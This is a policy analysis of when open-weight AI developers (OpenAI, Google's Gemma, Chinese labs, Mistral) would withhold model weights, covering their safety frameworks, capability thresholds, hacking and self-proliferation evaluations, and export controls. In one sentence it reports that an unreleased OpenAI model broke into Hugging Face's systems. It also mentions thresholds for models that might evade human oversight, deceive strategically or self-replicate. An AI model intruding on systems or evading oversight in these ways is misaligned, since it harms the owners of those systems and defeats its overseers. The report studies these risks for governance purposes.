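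On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On August 18, OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had already begun rewriting it.

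OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the April 2025 announcement of version 2 of its framework. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but apparently had not finished. It may have replaced version 2 since then. The rating delayed Astra's release, but by the end of September OpenAI was selling access to the model through its API.

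### The next open model

In early November 2026, the newest entries on OpenAI's list of releases, which went back to late September, included no open-weight model. If OpenAI publishes another frontier model's weights under version 2, it should again test the model as released and after fine-tuning, but it would not have to compare the model with other open models.

A modified version of gpt-oss might not need a new study. Under version 2, if OpenAI fine-tunes or distils a model from one it has rated below High, the new model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This saves effort on minor variants, but OpenAI decides which variants count as minor.

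OpenAI would find it harder to approve a much more capable open model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from retraining a model for dangerous tasks. Without such a method, OpenAI would have to keep a High model's weights closed or justify weaker safeguards by pointing to its rivals' releases.

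## What does Google promise about Gemma?

Google has published no rule for when it would withhold the weights of a Gemma model. Gemma is its family of open-weight models, built with the research and technology behind its closed Gemini models. Two texts come close to such a rule. In its recent reports on Gemma, Google promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also has a safety framework that requires a review before the lab releases a dangerous model, but the framework doesn't mention Gemma and may not cover it.

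These texts matter a great deal because Google cannot recall Gemma. Farabet and Lacombe reported in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (2026) that downloads had passed one billion by August 2026.

### Capability levels and alert thresholds

The quotations here are from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, 2026. It was still the newest version on the company's list in late July.

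The framework's main thresholds are its critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route if it had no mitigations. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not put a number on "severe".

| Area | What a model at the critical level can do | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
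| Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a reasonable result | 2+ |
| AI research, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

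The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND that rates how well a company protects model weights from theft. For the three kinds of misuse, Google measures how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. Rivals' models therefore do not affect whether a Google model reaches a critical level, but they can affect how Google responds if it does.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and another covers models that might evade human oversight.

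Google sets an alert threshold slightly below a critical level, to warn it that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If Google thought that a model that solved nine of twelve hard hacking challenges would be at the critical level for cyber risk, it might set the alert at six. The framework doesn't give actual values. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan, which usually means more mitigations. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include moving the threshold. That is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets Google clear a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

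Google promises to assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It may deploy a model that reaches no level. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must develop safeguards, estimate the residual risk and write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Under its general withholding clause, Google may deploy the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case.

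Google doesn't say who belongs to that governance function. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement overall but called its new governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgment.

### Published weights under the framework

Google's definition of deployment is broad enough to include publishing weights, although Google does not list this as a form of deployment. The glossary, added in version 3.1, describes external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google", including general releases to the public. Posting a model on Hugging Face fits that description.

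The framework does mention open release in its security rules. Before Google externally deploys a model at a critical level for misuse, it must judge that mitigations have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. It must also either protect the weights to the recommended standard or judge its protection adequate on other grounds, such as that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google needs an exception like this to publish such a model, and OpenAI's framework lacks one.

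The exception removes only the security condition. Suppose a future Gemma model reached the biological level because it could help an amateur produce a pathogen. Google's list of possible safeguards includes safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and fixes for newly discovered attacks. Only the safety training would remain in a downloaded copy, and Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove it. The residual risk would be about as high as it was without safeguards, so Google ought to withhold the weights.

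However, Google may consider what other public models can do. It writes that the marginal risk from its own deployment is "likely low" if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations. So if a rival had already published an equally helpful model with weaker refusals, Google could accept the residual risk, cite the benefits of openness and publish a model above its own critical level. Unlike OpenAI, Google would not have to acknowledge this publicly. It promises only that it will "aim to" inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

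Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) already contained both the open-release exception and the reasoning about other models. It introduced the two conditions with "if, for example", so Google could have accepted a model on some other basis. Version 3.1 dropped "for example", which makes the wording of the conditions stricter.

### Is Gemma a frontier model?

The framework applies to frontier models, whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", but it doesn't specify which other models. The more natural reading is that it covers Google's best models, which would exclude Gemma as long as it stays well behind Gemini. A literal reading would also cover Gemma 4, because it easily beats Gemma 3. Google "may" check whether a non-frontier model needs a full assessment, but it doesn't have to.

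Google has nevertheless cited the framework when releasing Gemma. In both the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it wrote that its testing upheld the framework's commitments, but it did not explain which commitments applied to Gemma. The Gemma 4 report also cites the 2024 announcement of the framework's first version, although version 3.1 was already in force.

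Google reports on Gemini models more fully than on Gemma models. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate document about that model and the framework's risk domains. No comparable report seems to exist for any Gemma model.

Specialised models are another gap, because a frontier model must also "display significant generality". On December 1, 2026, Google released CellGemma, which predicts how cells respond to drugs and gene edits (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). It cannot hold a conversation, and its predictions about gene activity don't seem obviously useful for making a weapon. But a more dangerous biology model could be just as narrow, and the framework would probably not cover it.

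### From extensive tests to none reported

In its first report, *Gemma* (2024), Google called the release irreversible and admitted that it could not prevent bad actors from fine-tuning the model. It expected a negligible effect on overall risk because more capable systems were already available. As capabilities advanced, it wrote, it "may explore extended testing, staggered releases or alternative access mechanisms". This is the closest Google came to describing how it might hold back a future Gemma model, but it does not commit Google to any of these measures.

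Google published its most detailed tests for severe risks a few months later, in *Gemma 2* (2024). The paper compared the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, to Gemini models.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking challenges (InterCode-CTF) | 34 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking challenges | 1 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Harder hacking challenges (Hack the Box) | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
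| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Steps completed within those tasks | 22 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Participants persuaded to click a suspicious link | 34% | 36% |
| Participants persuaded to run unknown code | 11% | 17% |

Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and obtains the resources to keep running. In Google's tests of this ability, Gemma 2 could not finish even the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet. Google also gave it multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards and described its knowledge as low, but did not publish the scores. These results are good evidence that the model was far from dangerous in 2024.

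Google chose to test Gemma 3 less. It argued that thoroughly evaluating a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones, so it would reserve detailed tests for models that might pose a heightened risk. It still repeated the questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, because Gemma 3 was better at science, and again reported low knowledge without giving scores.

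The argument is reasonable if the stronger model is ahead in every dangerous skill and safe without safeguards. Google's results for Gemma 2 show that the first condition can fail. Gemma 2 was far behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at hacking but nearly matched it on self-proliferation steps, and it scored 72% against Gemini's 67% on one test of detecting vulnerabilities in code. The second condition fails if Google considers a Gemini model acceptable partly because it can monitor Gemini's users, which it cannot do with Gemma's.

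Google published the Gemma 4 weights on April 2, 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (2026), a record of the model by the Irish research group AIAL. In the technical report, released in July, Google claims that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". But the results there cover content safety, such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, and not weapons or hacking. Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, makes the same claim and also gives no results for weapons or hacking. Google may have run those tests and kept the results private, or its claim may refer only to the content tests.

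| Generation | Largest model | Graduate-level science score (GPQA Diamond) | Severe-risk results in the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 7 billion parameters | – | None |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 27 billion | 34.3% | Hacking, vulnerability detection, self-proliferation, persuasion, hazardous knowledge |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 27 billion | 42.4% | Hazardous knowledge only |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 31 billion | 84.3% | None |

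Gemma 3 gained eight points on this science test, and Google decided to check its knowledge of weapons. Gemma 4, which reasons at length before it answers, gained another 42 points, but Google reported no such check. Google also did not repeat two statements it had made for all three earlier generations, that releasing weights is irreversible and that the new models would have a negligible effect on overall risk.

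### No reported malicious fine-tuning

None of the four technical reports describes a test of Gemma after malicious fine-tuning. For the severe-risk tests on Gemma 2 and 3, Google used the versions it had trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which shows how an unmodified copy behaves but not what an attacker could make it do by modifying it. Google also published the first generation's base models, which had not been through this later safety training, so users could start from those instead of having to remove the training.

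The framework does not fill this gap. Google wants its evaluators to give a model suitable software tools and computing power, along with "other augmentations", but does not mention retraining, which Meta's framework requires for open releases. A chart on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, gives the 31-billion-parameter model 1451 points and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI did test with retraining, 1354. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not which model is more dangerous, but a lead this large makes it hard to argue that Gemma 4 was too weak to be worth testing with retraining.

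### What the licences changed

Google released the first Gemma models under terms of use that required users to follow its Gemma Prohibited Use Policy. Like Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, these terms bound users, not the developer.

Google releases Gemma 4 and CellGemma under Apache 2.0, which does not list forbidden uses. Google still publishes guidance on responsible use and encourages developers to add their own safeguards, but the change of license removes a contractual ground for acting against a business that misuses the models. Because the license places fewer conditions on users, more depends on Google's decision whether to publish a model.

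### What the Seoul pledge adds

Google also signed the Seoul commitments, so it has promised not to deploy a frontier model if it cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds. Those thresholds are most likely its critical capability levels. Together, the pledge and the framework mean that Google should not publish a frontier-level Gemma model that reaches a critical level unless it can reduce the remaining risk to a level it considers acceptable.

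Both documents cover only frontier models, however. For a Gemma model that trails the frontier, Google's only promise is the sentence about benefits that "significantly outweigh" foreseeable risks. This standard applies to every Gemma model and sounds stricter than the framework's, which requires only that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. But Google doesn't specify a threshold, a test or who decides whether a model meets the standard. To show that Google had broken the promise, an outsider would have to prove that Google published a model while doubting that its benefits significantly outweighed its risks.

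### Small models as a policy or a practice

Google could reasonably reply that it needs no special rule because Gemma models are small and behind the frontier. In June 2026 the largest Gemma 4 model ranked 43rd on Arena, which ranks models by human preference, behind several Chinese open models with over 700 billion parameters. Anyone looking for the most capable open model would have chosen one of those, so Gemma may well have added little risk.

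But size is becoming a worse guide to ability. Gemma's largest model grew only from 27 to 31 billion parameters between 2024 and 2026, while its science score more than doubled. Google advertises that Gemma 4 rivals much larger open models. A compressed copy needs only about 19 gigabytes of memory, so people can run and modify it far more easily than a model twenty times its size.

Keeping Gemma small is also Google's practice rather than its policy. Google says it chooses the size so that the models can run on hardware such as phones and home computers. It has not promised in the framework or the technical reports to keep Gemma below a certain size or a certain amount less capable than Gemini. Google could publish a Gemma model as capable as its best Gemini without breaking any promise about size, but that model would clearly fall under the framework.

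## Which Chinese open developers have made no such promise?

None of the leading Chinese open-weight developers has published its own rule for when it would withhold a model's weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Baidu never signed the Seoul commitments. Z.AI, MiniMax and 01.AI did sign, promising not to deploy a frontier model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds, but they have not published any thresholds.

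This section covers what was public on December 5, 2026, and companies may have unpublished internal rules. None of the twelve companies on METR's list of safety frameworks is Chinese, and searches of model pages and of Chinese and English news up to December 5 found no withholding clause.

| Developer | Open models | Seoul commitments | Own thresholds or withholding clause | Chinese industry pledge of 2024 | Severe-risk tests of recent models |
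|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not signed | None found | Signed | None found |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Not signed | None found | Signed | None found |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Not signed | None found | Unclear | Hacking tests by the American and British governments |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Not signed | None found | Signed | None found |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | Not signed | None found | Signed | None found |
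| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Signed 2024 | None found | Unclear | Hacking scores, but nothing on biology in the model card |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | Signed 2025 | None found | Unclear | None found |
| 01.AI | Yi | Signed 2025 | None found | Unclear | None found |

### Companies that never signed in Seoul

DeepSeek published the complete weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change it almost without restriction. In a 2025 *Nature* article about the company's R1 model, its researchers wrote that others could weaken a public model's safety protections by training it further, but they did not say how dangerous a model would have to be for DeepSeek to withhold it.

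Alibaba has published Qwen models of many sizes, and developers around the world build on them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss release in August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have run such tests privately and judged the models safe, but outsiders could not verify that.

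Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The best public evidence about its dangers comes from the American and British AI institutes, which assessed its hacking ability that month. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites their finding that the best Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber capability. That is a reason to worry less about K3, but Moonshot had already decided to release the model when the institutes tested it. In late October, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. Such a measure can reduce misuse, but it doesn't commit Moonshot to withholding a future model.

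Tencent publishes some of its Hunyuan models. It has expertise in security, and its Xuanwu laboratory was among the teams that used Z.AI's models to look for flaws in real software. Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 but has kept the larger ERNIE 5.0 closed. ByteDance sells access to its best models and publishes few weights. It set up a new safety department in autumn 2026, according to Concordia AI. The department could evaluate a model and recommend against releasing it, but without a public rule, nobody could tell whether ByteDance had followed the recommendation.

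Public risk assessments before launch seem to be rare. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article about Chinese developers, that only nine of 857 model releases had one. A total that large must include many small models and minor variants, for which nobody would expect a full assessment, so the figure of about 1% probably understates how common assessments are for flagship models.

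### Companies that signed but set no thresholds

Z.AI was the only Chinese company among the original signatories in Seoul. Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the absence of other Chinese companies a substantial limitation of the pledge. When it signed, Z.AI was only third in market share among Chinese companies supplying language models to businesses.

Z.AI was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025 but has not done so. It did work with Concordia AI on 2026 guidance for others, which recommends withholding open models that fall in a red zone. If Z.AI adopted that guidance as its own policy and specified which test results put a model in the red zone, it would have a withholding clause at least as clear as Meta's.

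MiniMax signed the pledge in February 2025. MLex noted that Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in MiniMax, but a company's pledge does not bind its investors.

01.AI signed at the same time, but its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in early 2025 that the company would stop training very large models and concentrate on applications. Its signature probably has little practical effect, since the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. The signatures of Z.AI and MiniMax matter more, because both companies are still releasing large models.

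### The industry pledge of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the country's AI Industry Alliance issued in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs the alliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are among the signatories. The table marks the other companies "unclear" because the two English accounts used here name only some of the seventeen.

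According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the companies committed to setting up teams to manage safety risks, testing their models rigorously, protecting data, securing their infrastructure, being more transparent and doing safety research. None of these commitments is a risk threshold or a promise to withhold a model.

The Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul commitments on testing and transparency, but not on the decision to release a model. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* overlooks this difference when it describes the pledge as closely mirroring those commitments. Suppose a company tested a new model and found that it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would have to reduce that risk below its threshold or not deploy the model. Under the Chinese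 pledge as AGORA summarises it, the company would have met its duty by running the test and could still publish the weights.

The alliance presented a longer text, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. According to the accompanying announcement, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), the framework adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks to the 2024 pledge. The organisers planned to implement it with the signatories through disclosures, tests and verification. The announcement describes the addition on frontier risks only in general terms and gives no level of risk at which a company should stop. Disclosure could still be useful, because a company that regularly published its test results would find it harder to release a model that had done badly.

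### Red lines without a company behind them

The Chinese document most like a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, whose first version Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It uses "red lines" for intolerable thresholds and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the method to existing models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. A model below the yellow line in an area is in the green zone, and its developer may deploy it routinely with monitoring. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should strengthen its mitigations and control how it deploys the model. If a model is above the red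 line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

Suspending deployment above a red line is a withholding rule. The rule for the yellow zone could be nearly as strict for open-weight models, because a developer cannot control how a model is deployed once anyone can download it. The laboratory found no model above a red line, but it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. A developer that followed the framework strictly would therefore have had to explain how it could publish such a model.

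No law or contract obliges DeepSeek, Alibaba or anyone else to follow the framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes its own open models, the InternLM family, so it is the Chinese developer closest to having thresholds. But the framework only recommends rules to developers in general, which is weaker than a promise by the laboratory to follow them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's risk report to version 1.5 in February 2026.

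Concordia AI also tests models from many companies on a public monitoring platform. In August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia set this threshold itself, and crossing it has no automatic consequence for the model's developer. Outside tests partly make up for the lack of results from developers, but they usually come after the weights are public.

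### The national governance framework

TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, released the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise when people use it, and indirect effects on society. The risks of use already included helping people who seek knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that version functioned more like a declaration of goals and principles.

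Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, paid more attention to open models than version 1.0 did. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds in it growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. This is evidence of what Chinese experts and officials worry about, but both versions mainly match risks with countermeasures and set no level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private.

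TC260 published the current version of the framework, 3.0, in September 2026. All the versions are guidance, so even a clear recommendation to withhold dangerous weights would not oblige a company to do so unless a regulator made it a rule.

### Two weeks in August

The clearest case of a Chinese company holding back weights because of risk is Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

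In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI wrote that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". But the company had trained the model to do cyber tasks by letting it practise them in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Presumably, the company was surprised by how well the training had worked.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
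|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack on a real flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Working attacks, out of 869 tasks | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Working attacks, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |

The scores support Z.AI's concern. The older model could already find most of the flaws in CyberGym, and a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.3% on the same test. But GLM-5.3 could turn flaws into attacks more often. Exploiting a flaw is harder than finding one, and more worrying, because a person who knows about a flaw but cannot exploit it does little damage.

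During the delay, Z.AI gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy. Z.AI acknowledged on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model after releasing the weights.

Z.AI published the weights on August 28, two weeks after the announcement. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the company spent the time on additional, comprehensive safety evaluations. The model card contains capability scores but no results from those evaluations. It gives no refusal rate, no tests for biological risk or after malicious fine-tuning, and no threshold that the model had to stay under.

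Z.AI fixed the length of the delay in advance and did not say what finding would extend it, so the delay looks more like time to prepare for a release than a decision about whether to release. It may still have been useful, since defenders with early access could look for flaws before attackers had the model. Z.AI could also have postponed the release again if it had found something alarming, but outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have led it to do so.

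The delay also covered only the larger model. Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with its weights by August 27, a day before the larger model's weights came out, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). That would be reasonable if the smaller model was much worse at hacking. GLM-5.3 also uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, so delaying its release could keep from the public only what the later training had added. Most of what the model knows about biology, for example, was already available.

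Z.AI's licence requires a security review only if a company with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, so the requirement does little against criminals. It might help Z.AI negotiate with large cloud providers, since Lambert notes that other developers use revenue limits in their licences to arrange a share of hosting income.

Z.AI also had a commercial interest in describing its model as almost too good at hacking, because the claim advertised its security product. The launch came while Chinese developers were raising their prices, and 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, treats security as one of the model's main attractions. Working with more than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University's, Z.AI had used its models to identify 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Still, safety was probably part of the reason for the delay, since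 the test scores show a real jump and two weeks without public weights put Z.AI at some disadvantage in a market where new models arrive almost weekly.

### Closed models and quiet months

Baidu kept ERNIE 5.0 closed, but no public statement that it did so because of a risk threshold turned up in Chinese or English news up to December 5, 2026. Baidu sells access to its models and may not want to give its best one away.

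By mid-October, people in the industry were also asking why Moonshot and Z.AI had been so quiet since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Lambert called this "a very nuanced question" and did not answer it. A gap of two or three months between flagship models is not strong evidence that a company is withholding one. The company might be short of chips, training a larger model or waiting for officials, and without an announcement there is no reason to count its silence as restraint.

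Rising prices, rather than safety concerns, may lead some Chinese developers to publish less in future. The average price of output from Chinese models sold through an API rose from about 12.2 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4-Pro from 6 to 27 yuan in August. The more a developer earns from running its own models, the more it loses when other companies can host them too.

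### Why they publish and do not promise

The developers have said more about why they publish weights than about why they have no rule for withholding them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that an advantage based on secrecy would not last. He saw open source as more cultural than commercial, and thought it helped attract people to the company.

Z.AI argues that openness helps defenders, writing on X that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield." Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models is one good example. American models declined to help because of their guardrails, so Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead. This supports publishing capable models in general, but it does not settle what to do with a model that would help attackers much more than defenders.

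Specialists on Chinese policy give further reasons for open releases, which the companies have less cause to advertise. Webster points out that open releases help start-ups get attention from investors and talented staff. They also suit companies that have too few chips and struggle to serve many users while training the next model, because others can run the published weights on their own hardware. Moonshot would therefore give up more by promising to withhold weights than OpenAI, which has far more computing power for selling access to a closed model.

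In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) found that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, though it was not the only cause. They saw no guarantee that this support would continue, and were also unsure whether the companies' various ways of making money from open weights would work in the long run.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, described the Chinese AI community as less concerned with when human-level AI will arrive or whether it will rapidly improve itself, and more with useful applications. This attitude could also help explain why few companies have written rules about catastrophic thresholds. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese institutions have written several documents containing such rules, and Z.AI helped with one of them.

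### What the government has allowed

Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop a company from releasing weights, by law or by other means. It follows that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because people in China with a private AI model still have to communicate on closely monitored platforms. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

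President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, is compatible with either policy. He called for encouraging open source, but also for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension, not as an endorsement of open weights regardless of the danger. A week earlier, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change.

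On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, exporting a large language model's core technology would require a licence if the model used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China classes as core national data.

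*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls below it but counts as one of the top ten. The controls would have little effect on these three models because the draft exempts technology already in the public domain. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but the exemption does not cover it because Baidu has not published the model.

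*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, says new open releases would get automatic licences, more or less as soon as the company applies. The account also argues that open weights help safety because many more organisations can afford to test a model than to train one. That is true, but nobody can recall a published model if those tests find something dangerous.

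These limits measure a model's size and rank, unlike a safety framework's thresholds, which concern the harm it could do. A model with 50 billion parameters that was unusually good at designing pathogens could fall below all three limits, while a huge but harmless translation model would need a licence. Two other entries on the list come closer to addressing danger directly, as the ministries proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and to restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. It is unclear whether either entry would cover a general model such as GLM-5.3, which Z.AI trained to find flaws.

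The ministries asked companies to register planned exports before the rules were final. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licences, as ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) also reported. The stated purpose of registration is to tell officials what companies intend to export, and neither company's registration is known to have involved a test for misuse.

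Concordia AI wrote that the controls did not mean the end of open weights. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in Singapore's Straits Times, agreed that Beijing was not stopping open-weight releases but said it was making clear that it could. If the ministries stopped granting licences automatically, they could keep a model's weights in China even though its developer had never promised to withhold them. They could do this to protect a technological lead or to prevent harm.

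## What binds open developers in Europe?

The EU's AI Act binds open developers in Europe more firmly than their own promises do. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful new models to assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not they publish the weights. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. Voluntary promises add little to these requirements. Mistral is the only European company among the twenty that signed the Seoul commitments, and it has not published the safety framework it promised there.

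### Mistral and Large 4

Searches up to December 5, 2026 found no risk thresholds or withholding clause from Mistral. The company may have an unpublished framework, since the EU's Code of Practice requires one for the most powerful models but lets companies share the full text only with regulators.

In its public statements, Mistral favours releasing model weights. When it published Large 4, it said it was "committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, argued that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Customers had reason to care about this after an American export-control directive in June forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Mistral advertises this permanence as a benefit, but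 it also makes a dangerous release impossible to undo.

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, keeping the weights on its own servers. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral planned to publish the weights on October 27. It published them on October 29. Between the preview and the release, Mistral let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities attack a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was a sensible test because such a version is closer to what an attacker could make from the weights.

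However, Mistral kept training the model during those three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers kept receiving new versions, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published. Mistral had also announced the timing of the release before the tests were finished, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and it is not publicly known what test result, if any, would have delayed it.

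The main safety figure Mistral published is a refusal rate. An unmodified copy of Large 4 refused 96.6% of harmful cyber requests drawn from three public tests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No results on biological risk, or on a copy after malicious fine-tuning, had turned up by December 5.

A test after malicious fine-tuning would have been worth publishing, because Large 4 is good at hacking. The preview version solved 93% of the challenges in Cybench, about the same share as Muse Spark 1.1, for which Meta could not rule out a high cyber rating. Mistral has no public rule for what it should do after such a score. The added danger may still have been small, because other open models had similar skills. On an index of how well models find, reproduce and patch software flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, while two Chinese open models scored 56% and 57%, according to Mistral's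 own chart.

### Developers whose models are small or narrow

The Seoul commitments cover only frontier general-purpose models, so signing them would commit most other European open developers to little.

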